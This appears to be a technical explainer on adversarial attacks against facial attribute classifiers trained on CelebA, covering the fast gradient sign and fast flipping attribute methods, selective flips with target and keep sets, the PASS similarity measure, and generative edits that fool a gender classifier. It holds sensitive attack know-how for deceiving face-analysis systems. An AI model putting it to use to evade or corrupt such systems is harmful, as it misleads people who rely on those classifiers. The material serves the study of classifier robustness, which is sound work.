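# Adversarial attacks on facial attribute classifiers: changing chosen attributes while leaving the others intact

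## Facial attribute classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A facial attribute classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and outputs whether each property on a fixed list is present or absent. These properties, called facial attributes, are ones a person could name at a glance, such as a smile, glasses or a moustache. Most current classifiers of this kind are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that training fits to labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to change the network's output, that a human viewer barely notices, if at all. Because the classifier produces many outputs for one photograph, an attacker can try to change some and leave the rest intact, for example by switching Smiling from present to absent without changing Male or Eyeglasses.

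An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's output but leaves the face looking the same to a person, whereas photo editing changes how the face looks. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) separates the recognition of attributes in a given image from attribute manipulation, in which a generative model redraws the face so that the person visibly smiles or loses a beard.

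### CelebA and its labels

Most research on facial attributes relies on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from online media. By the count in *SEMASIA* (2026), a dataset paper that draws on it, CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with an official division into 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. Every image carries 40 binary labels. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Guided Multi-Task Network for Face Attribute Recognition*, sort them by region of the face:

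| Region | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Mouth | 5 o'Clock Shadow, Big Lips, Mouth Slightly Open, Mustache, No Beard, Wearing Lipstick |
| Ear | Wearing Earrings |
| Lower face | Double Chin, Goatee, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Necktie |
| Cheeks | High Cheekbones, Rosy Cheeks, Sideburns |
| Nose | Big Nose, Pointy Nose |
| Eyes | Arched Eyebrows, Bags Under Eyes, Bushy Eyebrows, Eyeglasses, Narrow Eyes |
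| Hair | Bald, Bangs, Black Hair, Blond Hair, Brown Hair, Gray Hair, Receding Hairline, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair, Wearing Hat |
| Whole face | Attractive, Blurry, Chubby, Heavy Makeup, Male, Oval Face, Pale Skin, Smiling, Young |

CelebA's labels are very unbalanced. About 77% of the faces are labeled Young, while Bald is so rare that a program that always answered "absent" would be wrong on only 2.24% of the test images. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, calculated that a program that ignores the image and always gives the more common training-set answer for each attribute has an average error of 19.96% across all the attributes. An average accuracy of 80% on CelebA is therefore no better than guessing this way.

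A classifier can have high accuracy on an attribute and still detect it poorly. A per-attribute table in *CASL* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists a CelebA classifier with 89.5% accuracy on Wearing Necklace. Its recall is 30.2%, so it misses about seven necklaces in ten. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on faces with the attribute and on faces without it, is 63.9%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

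The CelebA labels may also be wrong. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators label faces independently and found agreement of 95% or more on only 12 of the 40 attributes. Agreement on High Cheekbones, Pointy Nose and Oval Face was essentially random. CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate appearances of the same face, and between 10 and 860 of these carry contradictory labels, depending on the attribute. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) adds that the documentation gives little information on who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases, and treats Attractive as a record of the annotators' taste. These problems matter little for an attack on Eyeglasses, but an attack that changes Oval Face from present to absent reverses an answer on which two people could not reliably agree.

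### Separate networks and multi-label networks

There are two ways to get 40 answers out of neural networks. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained 40 separate networks, one per attribute. Each has the 16-layer VGG design, a standard architecture for images, takes a face of 178 by 218 pixels as its input x, and outputs one number, the score f(x). The label y is +1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent, and training reduces the Euclidean loss

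J = (f(x) − y)²

averaged over the training images. To turn the score into an answer, one compares it with a threshold of 0: above it the attribute counts as present, otherwise as absent.

Rudd, Günther and Boult (2016), in *MOON*, put all 40 attributes into a single network instead. MOON (mixed objective optimization network) has the same 16-layer design, except that the last layer has 40 outputs f₁(x) to f₄₀(x), each with its own label yᵢ and the same threshold of 0. In the plain version the loss is the sum of the individual ones:

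J = Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − yᵢ)²

All the attributes share every layer except the last. All 40 scores therefore depend on the same internal features, and a change to the pixels that alters those features can affect every score at once. Sharing layers also saves a lot of space. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FAR-AMTN*, give MOON's size as 138 million parameters, so 40 separate networks of that design would need about 5.5 billion.

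The shared network makes imbalance harder to correct. A separate network for Bald can be trained on more bald men, but in a multi-label network every added image also has labels for 39 other attributes, so balancing one attribute upsets the balance of others. Rudd and colleagues therefore weight the loss. For each attribute, they compare the shares of positive and negative labels in the training set with a target share, and multiply the squared error on the over-represented label by a weight below 1. If 77% of the faces are Young and the target is one half, the weight on Young faces is 0.23/0.77, or about 0.3. In practice, they use the weight as a probability, so a Young face contributes to training the Young output about 30% of the time, and otherwise the program sets its gradient for that attribute to zero.

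The effect of weighting MOON's training shows how much the usual error measure favours predicting the more common answer. Without weighting, MOON errs on 9.06% of the test labels, but its balanced error, which gives equal weight to faces with and without the attribute, is 21.41%. Weighting with a target of one half for every attribute raises the plain error to 13.67% and lowers the balanced error to 12.98%. The comparisons of accuracy and robustness use the unweighted version, which learns the rarer answer poorly for many attributes.

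The Euclidean loss was an unusual choice. Its designers argued that attributes such as Big Nose come in degrees, and that the common alternatives drive scores to extremes. Later classifiers mostly treat each attribute as a probability, with a natural threshold at one half. *Task-adaptive Q-Face* (2024), for example, uses binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The choice of loss hardly affects accuracy. When Rozsa and colleagues retrained their separate networks with softmax, which outputs probabilities for "present" and "absent" that sum to one, the average error rose from 9.20% to 9.30%, a statistically insignificant difference.

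MOON is a multi-label classifier, whereas most of the literature on adversarial attacks deals with multi-class classifiers. In multi-class classification, exactly one answer is right, such as cat, dog or lorry, and the output probabilities sum to one, so raising one leaves less for the others. The output rule of a multi-label network does not link the attributes in this way. It allows any combination of MOON's 40 attributes, about 1.1 trillion in all, including contradictory ones such as Goatee and No Beard together. If some attributes change together, the cause therefore lies in the features and the training data.

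Multi-task learning is a looser term for networks whose outputs may be of different kinds. In *FaceXFormer* (2024), for example, one network marks out the regions of a face, estimates the angles of the head, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, estimates age and recognises attributes. Multi-label is the more exact term for MOON, because all its outputs are yes-or-no predictions. Rudd and colleagues and the FAR-AMTN paper both call it multi-task because they treat each attribute as a separate task.

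### Accuracy then and now

The older systems in this comparison did not train a network to predict attributes directly. FaceTracer used hand-picked image features. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced LNets+ANet along with CelebA. LNets+ANet used two networks to find the face and a third to extract features, then classified each attribute with its own support vector machine (an older type of classifier that fits a dividing surface between two classes).

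| System | Average error on CelebA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | 19.96% | Rozsa and colleagues |
| FaceTracer | 18.88% | Rudd and colleagues |
| LNets+ANet | 12.70% | Rudd and colleagues |
| Separate networks, about 2 passes through the data | 9.78% | Rudd and colleagues |
| Separate networks, fully trained | 9.20% | Rozsa and colleagues |
| MOON | 9.06% | Rudd and colleagues |
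| FAR-AMTN | 7.60% | Gao and colleagues |

Rudd and colleagues concluded that training on all attributes together works better than training on each alone, based on the gap between 9.78% and 9.06%. Most of that gap came from stopping the separate networks early. Rudd and colleagues had continued training for four attributes and seen little improvement, but when all 40 networks were trained to convergence, which took between two and ten passes, the gap shrank to 0.14 percentage points. Rozsa and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.05 for the remaining difference and consider it non-significant. Because the two designs are almost equally accurate, accuracy is unlikely to explain any difference in their robustness to attacks.

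FAR-AMTN, a network that shares its lower layers and applies separate attention to seven groups of attributes, has the highest accuracy among recent papers at 92.40%, or 7.60% error. The mask-guided network by an overlapping team reaches 92.30%. Even the higher figure may not be the record, because *Deep Multi-task Multi-label CNN for Effective Facial Attribute Classification* (2020) reports 92.98% for a competing method, which neither 2026 comparison includes. With or without that result, the error has fallen by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points since 2016. Bad labels are probably part of the reason. When Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for Mouth Slightly Open, a model they trained on the corrected set was more accurate on that attribute than any in earlier reports.

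Researchers use attribute classifiers to audit image collections and image generators. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) runs two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on faces in LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned web images, to measure which ages, races and genders it contains. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) applies FairFace to the output of eight image generators to look for demographic bias. Both audits assign each face to one category per attribute, so a face that scores near the boundary between "male" and "female" is still counted as one or the other. DeepFace estimates age in years, but these estimates are also grouped into brackets. Both audits are research uses, and neither paper documents a deployment by a company or a public authority. Papers on building classifiers also name searching photographs by description, recognising the same person across cameras,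 and editing faces as applications. A search for people with blond hair can either apply a threshold or rank the pictures by score. Rozsa and colleagues had the clearest yes-or-no use in mind in 2016, which is to reject a proposed face match because the genders differ. Face verification can also work without a threshold, by comparing the full lists of scores for two faces.

### Gradients, norms and the fast gradient sign attack

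Where a threshold turns the score into a decision, an attacker needs only to push the score across it. The tool for this comes from training itself. To train a network, a procedure called backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly; the list of these rates is the gradient with respect to the weights. The same procedure can hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as the variables. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, one number for each colour value in the image. A face of 178 by 218 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 116,412 of them. For a small perturbation η, the score changes by roughly the sum of each pixel change times its gradient entry:

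f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Σₖ ηₖ · ∂f/∂xₖ

Each of the 116,412 terms can be tiny, but if they all shift the score in the same direction, their sum can still be large enough to move it across the threshold. This is how a barely visible change can reverse a predicted attribute.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary distance between two points extended to many dimensions. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Raising every colour value in the image by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 341. Changing only one value, by 100, gives 100 under both norms. The two norms therefore rank these perturbations in opposite orders. Neither matches human perception well, because a slight shift or rotation of the picture is large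 under both but hardly visible.

The fast gradient sign attack (FGS), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, fits the L-infinity norm. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the weights and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. If no value may change by more than ε, this is the best single step under the linear approximation, because it moves each value by the full ε. If the L2 norm were limited instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, so values with larger gradient entries would change more. FGS needs only one gradient, whereas the optimisation method with which Szegedy and colleagues first produced such images needs several. To find the smallest sufficient ε, Rozsa and colleagues double the step until the decision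 changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval. An iterative version changes each colour value by one unit per step and recomputes the gradient after each step.

FGS has two problems on attribute networks. First, it raises the loss, which does not always move the score towards the threshold. For a face with the label +1 and a score of 0.8, the Euclidean loss grows as the score falls, so FGS pushes the score down towards 0, as intended. If the score is 1.2, the loss grows as the score rises, so FGS starts by pushing the score away from 0. Second, MOON's loss is a total over 40 attributes, so an attacker who raises it cannot choose which attributes reverse. An attack on a chosen attribute has to follow that attribute's own score.

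Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and architecture. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, which may be scores or just yes-or-no answers. The attacker can then try random changes and keep whatever works, but Rozsa and colleagues say this could take far too much computation. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a different network, to which they have full access, and rely on transfer, meaning that the same perturbation also works against the target network.

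## What counts as flipping one attribute and leaving the rest intact

A perturbation that stops a classifier from detecting a smile in a photograph may also reverse its answer for High Cheekbones. Whether the attack has then failed depends on whether the attacker needed that answer to stay the same. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's choice of which answers must stay the same in its definition of an attack. In one of its examples, a spammer wants an image system to mistake an advertisement for a harmless picture but still recognise it as scenery, so that the system recommends it to people who like scenery.

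### Target set, keep set and free set

Song and colleagues divide the labels into three sets that do not overlap. For a face classifier, these are:

- the target set A, the attributes whose answers the attacker wants to reverse
- the keep set B, the attributes whose answers must stay as they are
- the free set C, all the other attributes, whose answers may change or not

Let cᵢ(x) be the network's decision on attribute i, which is +1 if the score is above the threshold and −1 otherwise. A perturbation η is a selective flip if

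cᵢ(x + η) = −cᵢ(x) for every i in A

cᵢ(x + η) = cᵢ(x) for every i in B

and if the change to the image is too small for a person to notice. The target set must contain at least one attribute, but the other two sets may be empty. Because every answer is yes or no, the attacker need not specify the new answer. In multi-class classification, an attacker who wants "cat" to change may also have to say whether it should become "dog" or "lorry".

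The task gets easier as the free set grows. If the attacker targets one of 40 attributes and keeps the other 39, only one of the 1.1 trillion possible combinations of answers counts as a success. Moving ten attributes from the keep set to the free set raises the number of successful combinations to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

A non-targeted attack succeeds if any answer changes. This is equivalent to having any one attribute in the target set and leaving all the others free. At the other extreme, the target set contains every attribute, so the attacker must reverse every answer. Neither attack has a keep set, so neither tests whether the attacker can be selective. Reversing every answer is still very demanding, and on faces it would produce absurd results. For example, a brown-haired woman would have to be classified as bald and also as having black, blond and grey hair.

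Song and colleagues tried reversing either selected labels or all of them on photographs of everyday objects with 20 possible labels, such as "person" and "sheep". Their ML-CW method, which adapts an existing optimisation attack to many labels, needed a root-mean-square pixel change of about 2.4 to reverse two labels and keep the other 18. To reverse all 20, it used changes of 9 to 10 and still failed to reverse 55% of the labels in one dataset and 5% in a closely related one.

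### True label, original decision and original score

"Intact" can mean that the classifier's decision still matches the true label, that its decision is unchanged, or that its score is unchanged. Song and colleagues compare decisions with the true labels. They assume the classifier gets every label right before the attack, so the true label and the original decision are the same. Where the classifier makes mistakes, they suggest restricting the attack to the labels it gets right.

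This assumption would exclude a lot of face data. When Rozsa and colleagues ran MOON on 1,000 CelebA training images, 2,712 of its 40,000 decisions were wrong, or nearly three per face. If these errors were independent, only about 6% of the faces would have all 40 answers correct. Using the true label also causes a problem in the target set. If the network is already wrong about Eyeglasses, an unchanged image would count as a successful attack.

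The invented scores below show how the three meanings differ. The attacker wants to flip Eyeglasses and keep three other attributes. The threshold is 0.

| Kept attribute | True label | Score before | Score after | Matches true label after? | Same decision? | Same score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | present | −0.05 | 0.05 | yes | no | nearly |
| Smiling | present | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | yes | no |
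| Bald | present | −0.80 | −0.80 | no | yes | yes |

For Young, the perturbation corrected a mistake. Rozsa and colleagues call an unaltered image a natural adversarial sample if the network misclassifies it but an imperceptible perturbation would correct the error. For Smiling, a search that applies the threshold would still find the face, but one that ranks faces by score would put it much further down. For Bald, the network is equally wrong before and after the attack.

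The formula above uses the original decision because it is the best reference for most attacks. An attacker can observe it without knowing any true labels, and comparing against it captures only the changes that the perturbation caused. The original score is a stricter reference that matters when a system uses the scores themselves, as in face verification that compares two lists of scores. Rozsa and colleagues designed their attack on MOON, FFA (fast flipping attribute), to meet this stricter standard by moving one score and holding the others at their original values, but they evaluated the results by counting changed decisions.

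### Measuring whether a person would notice

A selective flip must also be hard to see, and the L2 and L-infinity norms measure this poorly. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) instead. It equals 1 for a perfect match and falls as the two images look less alike.

To compute PASS, a program first aligns the perturbed image with the original, so small shifts and rotations do not affect PASS. It searches for the homography that makes the two images correlate best. A homography is a 3 × 3 matrix that can describe a shift, a rotation, a rescaling or a change of viewing angle. Before comparing the images, the program subtracts each one's average brightness and divides by its overall magnitude, so lightening the whole picture does not disturb the alignment. In practice, the program works on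 greyscale copies. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), which also uses PASS, stops the search after 100 iterations or at a tolerance of 0.01.

The program then computes the structural similarity (SSIM) of the aligned images. Around each pixel, it takes a window of 11 by 11 pixels from the original (o) and from the perturbed image (p), and calculates the mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ of each window, along with the covariance σₒₚ between them. From these it computes three numbers:

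luminance = (2μₒμₚ + k₁) / (μₒ² + μₚ² + k₁)

contrast = (2σₒσₚ + k₂) / (σₒ² + σₚ² + k₂)

structure = (σₒₚ + k₃) / (σₒσₚ + k₃)

The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ prevent division by zero. The product of the three numbers is the local similarity, and PASS is its average over all pixels.

PASS gives different scores to a slightly lighter photograph and a grainy one, even when the norms are the same for both. In a grey area with a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, adding 10 to every value leaves contrast and structure at 1 and lowers luminance only to about 0.995. Adding 10 to half of the values and subtracting 10 from the other half, in a fine pattern unrelated to the picture, leaves the mean unchanged but raises the standard deviation to about 14. The local similarity then falls to about 0.67, ignoring the constants. Over a whole CelebA image, both changes have an L-infinity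 norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 3,412.

Rozsa and colleagues count a flip on a face as adversarial only if PASS is at least 0.95. The cut-off affects which attack looks better. On separate networks trained with softmax, iterative FGS reversed 88.5% of the correct decisions if any perturbation was allowed, compared with 80.5% for iterative FFA. With the cut-off at 0.95, FGS fell to 67.5% and FFA only to 78.4%. At 0.99, the figures were 21.9% and 64.8%. According to the 2016 paper that introduced PASS, the right cut-off may depend on the network and the dataset, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported with it.

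A high PASS does not guarantee that the face still has the same attributes. Because PASS uses greyscale images, it can miss a change of colour that leaves brightness the same, such as a different shade of lipstick. Averaging can also hide damage in a small area. If the local similarity is 0 on 4% of the pixels and 1 everywhere else, PASS is 0.96 and the image passes. In a CelebA image, 4% of the pixels is a square about 39 pixels wide, which is large enough to cover an eye. Song and colleagues set two separate conditions, that the perturbed image must be close to the original and that it must have the same true labels.

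### Judging all the attributes together

An attack that reliably preserves each attribute can still often change at least one of them. Suppose the attack always flips the target, and the classifier's answer for each of the 39 other attributes stays the same in 99% of images. If the failures are independent, all 39 answers stay the same in 0.99³⁹ of the images, or about 68%. To preserve all of them in 95% of images, the attack would need to preserve each one in about 99.87%.

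The failures may not be independent, so the share of images that come through intact could be higher or lower. It would be 99% if all the failures fell on the same images and 61% if no two failures fell on the same image. Each attribute's survival rate is the same in all three cases, so an evaluation has to check every condition on each image and count the images that meet them all.

Many papers on multi-label classification report the Hamming loss instead. In an attack, this is the share of answers that differ from those the attacker wanted. Pooling it over all the attributes is misleading because most attributes are usually in the keep set. If an attacker targets one of 40 attributes and does nothing, 39 answers are as desired and the Hamming loss is only 2.5%.

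Song and colleagues report separate losses for the target set and the keep set, so a low loss on the kept labels can't hide missed targets. In one test, they used a version of FGS to reverse two labels and keep 18. It changed only 0.64% of the kept labels but failed to reverse 90% of the targets. The pooled loss would have been 9.6%, barely better than the 10% from leaving the images unchanged.

Even two separate losses do not give the joint success rate, which is the share of images where the target flips and every other label stays the same. In the same test, ML-CW missed 5% of the targets and disturbed 0.39% of the kept labels, so the joint rate was somewhere between 83% and 95%, depending on how these failures overlapped. The joint rate should also count images where the target did not flip, because an attack that succeeds on only a few easy images may preserve everything else on them.

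### Contradictory answers

The definition allows the attacker to choose any target set and keep set, including combinations that produce contradictory labels. Suppose the network correctly labels a clean-shaven man No Beard and not Goatee, and an attacker targets Goatee while keeping No Beard. If the attack works, the network labels him both No Beard and Goatee. This is a valid selective flip, and a very precise one, since only the Goatee label is wrong. But the two labels cannot both be true, and anyone who reads them together can see that.

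*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of rules for such cases. Some attributes are mutually exclusive, so at most one can be present. Some attributes depend on another. Some groups are collectively exhaustive, so exactly one attribute in the group must be present. The paper's examples of contradictions include Goatee with No Beard, Bald with any hair colour, and any beard on a person who is not Male.

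These rules change how many answers an attacker must reverse to get a believable result. Adding a goatee to a clean-shaven man takes two reversals, Goatee and No Beard. Adding one to a woman takes three, because Male must also change. Removing the goatee from a bearded man may take only one, since he can still have another kind of beard. An attacker who wants consistent answers should therefore put linked attributes in the target set, or at least in the free set.

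Contradictory answers also occur without any attack. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *LogicNet*, found 235 CelebA images with both Mustache and No Beard marked as present, although the dataset otherwise treats a moustache as a beard, and 1,503 with both Bald and Receding Hairline. They then trained several networks on the CelebA labels and tested them on corrected ones. For a network trained with MOON's kind of weighting, balanced accuracy fell from 87.13% to 74.76% when they counted logically inconsistent predictions as wrong. Without the weighting, it fell only from 80.89% to 77.94%. They suspect that weighting makes contradictions more common because the network predicts "present" more often, and most of the rules forbid two attributes from being present together. A contradiction in the answers for a perturbed image may thus have been there before the attack, which can be checked only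 by comparing them with the answers for the original image.

### Attributes without a clear right answer

Attractive may have no true label. In their earlier audit of CelebA, Wu and colleagues found that two annotators disagreed about it on 377 of 1,000 images, compared with 16 for Goatee and 3 for Eyeglasses. CelebA's own labels for Attractive differed in 482 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces.

An attack can still flip Attractive under the definition above, because the definition refers to the network's original decision. A successful attack shows that the network assigns opposite labels to two pictures that a person could not tell apart. We can call this a weakness without deciding whether the person is attractive, but it would be wrong to call the new label an error and the old one correct.

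Attributes that sound objective can also have unreliable labels. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes both Goatee and No Beard as objective, whereas *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) treats No Beard as subjective, partly because so many of its CelebA labels are wrong. The papers address different questions, since people can agree about an attribute even when many of its existing labels are wrong. The two annotators in the audit differed on whether a face had a beard in only 34 of 1,000 images. But in samples of the existing labels, they judged 39.2% of the "absent" labels for No Beard and 57.4% of the "present" labels for Goatee to be wrong. An attack that changes Goatee from present to absent may therefore correct the network's prediction on some faces, even though the result is scored as an error against the CelebA label.

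### Edits that change the face itself

Some attacks change the face visibly. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) altered facial features to make a gender classifier give the wrong answer. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on CelebA test images, and they attacked it on 500 of them.

Their main tool was a Fader Network, a generative model that encodes a face and then redraws it with a chosen attribute set to any strength. The attack passes the redrawn photograph to the classifier and computes how far the score for the original gender exceeds the score for the other one. It then uses backpropagation through both networks to find whether to raise or lower the attribute's strength, and repeats the process until the classifier's answer changes or it reaches the step limit. The attacker can adjust only the strengths of a few attributes, not individual pixels.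 In some tests, they chained several single-attribute Fader Networks together or used another generative model, AttGAN. For comparison, they tried ten random combinations of attribute strengths per image and kept the one that harmed the classifier most.

| Features the attacker could edit | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
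| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, nose shape (chained) | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape, eye shape (chained) | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

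Editing three features with a single Fader Network worked better than editing one, but the two chained attacks, which both included nose shape, did slightly worse than editing nose shape alone. With five features in AttGAN, random edits fooled the classifier far more often than the optimised attack, so the optimisation was probably missing edits that would have worked. Joshi and colleagues also compared their method with attacks that could change any pixel value by as much as their strongest edits did. FGS left the classifier with 91.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner's stronger optimisation attack reduced it to zero.

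Whether the classifier has made an error depends on what the edited picture shows. If the attacker adds glasses to a photograph of a woman and the classifier labels her "male", it is wrong, because glasses do not change her gender. If the classifier also labels eyeglasses, changing that label from "absent" to "present" would be correct. After a visible edit, the classifier's decisions should therefore be compared with the true labels of the edited picture. Its original decisions are a fair reference only for attributes that the edit does not change.

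Other edits are harder to judge. A different nose, a younger face or an added moustache may also change which gender human viewers see, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that generative models do not separate attributes easily, so the slider for nose shape may also alter other features that suggest gender. They count an attack as successful whenever the classifier's answer changes. The fall to 52% with glasses alone is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the classifier than the much larger fall to 1% with age, chubbiness and pale skin. A smile is a similarly clean test. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (2023) edits smiles to compare its method with an attribute-editing attack on another gender classifier.

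The classifier in the 2019 experiments predicts only one attribute, so the experiments have no keep set and cannot show whether the edits would have left other predictions unchanged. On a network like MOON, an attack of this kind should change the prediction for the feature it edits. If the prediction for another attribute changes even though that attribute looks the same in the face, the change would be a collateral flip, meaning an unintended reversal outside the target set.

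## Flipping one attribute by following its gradient

FGS and FFA both compute a direction in which to change the pixels. FGS computes it from the training loss, and FFA from the score of the attribute the attacker wants to flip. Rozsa and colleagues introduced FFA in 2016 for networks with a single score and noted that it worked only on binary classifiers. In 2018, Rozsa and colleagues extended it to networks with many scores, such as MOON, and added an iterative variant.

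### The version for one score

The 2016 formula for the perturbation is

η = −w · ∂f(x)/∂x

where the positive weight w sets how far the pixels move. Read literally, the formula always lowers the score. That is right for a face with glasses and a score of 0.8, which has to fall to 0. But a face without glasses might have a score of −0.8, and the formula would push it further below the threshold.

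In the text around the formula, Rozsa and colleagues describe a procedure that works in both cases, "backpropagating the inverted classification score". Backpropagation starts from a number at the output and multiplies it by the network's derivatives on the way back to the pixels. Caffe, the software the group used, lets the user choose that number. Starting from −f(x) gives

η = −w · f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂x

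The factor f(x) now supplies the right sign, so a positive score falls and a negative one rises. Under the linear approximation, the new score is

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) · (1 − w · ‖∂f(x)/∂x‖²)

where the double bars stand for the L2 norm. The score reaches 0 when w = 1/‖∂f(x)/∂x‖². The perturbation then has an L2 norm of |f(x)| / ‖∂f(x)/∂x‖, which is an estimate of the distance to the boundary. To take invented numbers, a score of 0.8 and a gradient with a norm of 0.004 give a distance of 200. Spread over a CelebA image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.6 per colour value.

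Real networks are not linear, so Rozsa and colleagues find the weight with the same line search as for FGS. They compute the gradient once, at the original image, double the step until the decision changes, and then halve the last interval. With steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, the image has moved 1, 3, 7 and 15 units from the start. If the decision changes between 7 and 15, they try 11 next. The result is the smallest perturbation that changes the decision only along this line, and only if the decision does not change and change back within one of the large steps.

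FFA needs the network's score but not the true label, whereas the FGS formula contains the label.

### The version for many scores

For a network with many scores, FFA starts by writing down the scores the attacker would like to see. This target vector t is 0 for the chosen attribute i and equal to the current score for every other attribute:

tⱼ = 0 if j = i, and tⱼ = fⱼ(x) otherwise

If the network gives a face 0.8 for Eyeglasses, 0.6 for Young and −0.9 for Bald, the target vector for flipping Eyeglasses is 0, 0.6 and −0.9. The loss is half the squared distance between the target vector and the scores:

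L(x) = ½ Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

To bring the scores closer to the target, the attacker has to reduce this loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so the update must subtract it:

x ← x − ε · ∇ₓL(x)

The formula in the 2018 paper has a plus sign, η = ε · ∇ₓL(x). If ε is positive, adding this perturbation to the image raises the Eyeglasses score from 0.8. Rozsa and colleagues clearly intend the score to fall, because they describe the loss as moving the scores towards the target. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) present a related method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which pushes a network's internal features towards those of another image, for instance to make a face recognition system confuse two people. Their formula also lacks a minus sign, but their step-by-step algorithm subtracts the gradient. Zhang and Günther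 (2026), in *FAME*, adapt LOTS to show which pixels matter to a network's output, and they include the minus sign in the formula.

For a network with only one score, the loss is ½f(x)² and its gradient is f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂x. Subtracting this gradient gives the 2016 method, with ε in place of w, so the 2016 and 2018 papers report the same number of flips on the separate networks.

The iterative variant recomputes the gradient as the image changes. The description of iterative FFA matches the published loop for LOTS in the size of its steps and its treatment of fractions, so the procedure is probably this:

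1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that no colour value changes by more than 1.
3. Subtract the result from the current image, keeping every value between 0 and 255.
4. Round a copy of the image to whole numbers, and stop if the network's decision on the chosen attribute has changed for that copy.

The working image keeps fractional colour values because most values change by much less than 1 per step. For example, a value whose gradient entry is a tenth of the largest changes by 0.1. Rounding after every step would undo this change each time, but with fractions kept, the value changes by a full unit in ten steps. Iterative FGS doesn't need fractions because it changes every value by exactly 1.

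FFA's target is the threshold itself, so the gradient shrinks as the chosen score approaches it. The line search still crosses the threshold because it keeps moving in the same direction, and the iterative variant crosses it because step 2 scales even a tiny gradient up to a full step. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa and colleagues used a version of LOTS on an object classifier and avoided small gradients near the boundary by setting the target scores far beyond it, at 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others.

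### Whether the target vector protects the other attributes

The target vector looks as if it holds the other 39 scores in place. In the first step, it does nothing of the kind. With t held constant, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL(x) = Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ) · ∇ₓfⱼ(x)

At the original image, tⱼ equals fⱼ(x) for every attribute except the chosen one. Each of their factors is therefore 0, and only one term is left:

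∇ₓL(x) = fᵢ(x) · ∇ₓfᵢ(x)

This is the gradient one would get by ignoring the other attributes altogether. The squared loss penalises a kept score for having moved, and at the start none of them has. Since the line search follows this first direction all the way, the one-step version of FFA doesn't protect the other attributes at any point. Their scores change by roughly

fⱼ(x + η) − fⱼ(x) ≈ −ε · fᵢ(x) · (∇ₓfᵢ(x) · ∇ₓfⱼ(x))

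where the last factor is the dot product of the two gradients. A kept score stays still only if this product happens to be close to 0.

In the iterative variant, the other scores may have moved by the second step. Whether their terms correct this drift depends on when the program computes the target vector. If it computes the vector once, from the original image, a score that has drifted from 0.6 to 0.5 adds a term that pulls it back toward 0.6. If it computes a new vector from each temporary image, the target for that score also becomes 0.5, so the difference is 0 and the drift goes uncorrected.

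In a small example with two linear scores, Smiling starts at 0.8 and High Cheekbones at 0.3, and the attacker wants to flip only Smiling. The two gradients each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, so lowering Smiling along its gradient lowers High Cheekbones by half as much.

| Version of FFA | High Cheekbones when Smiling reaches 0 |
|---|---|
| One gradient and a line search | −0.10 (flipped) |
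| Iterative, new target vector at every step | −0.10 (flipped) |
| Iterative, target vector fixed at the original scores | about 0.30 (kept) |

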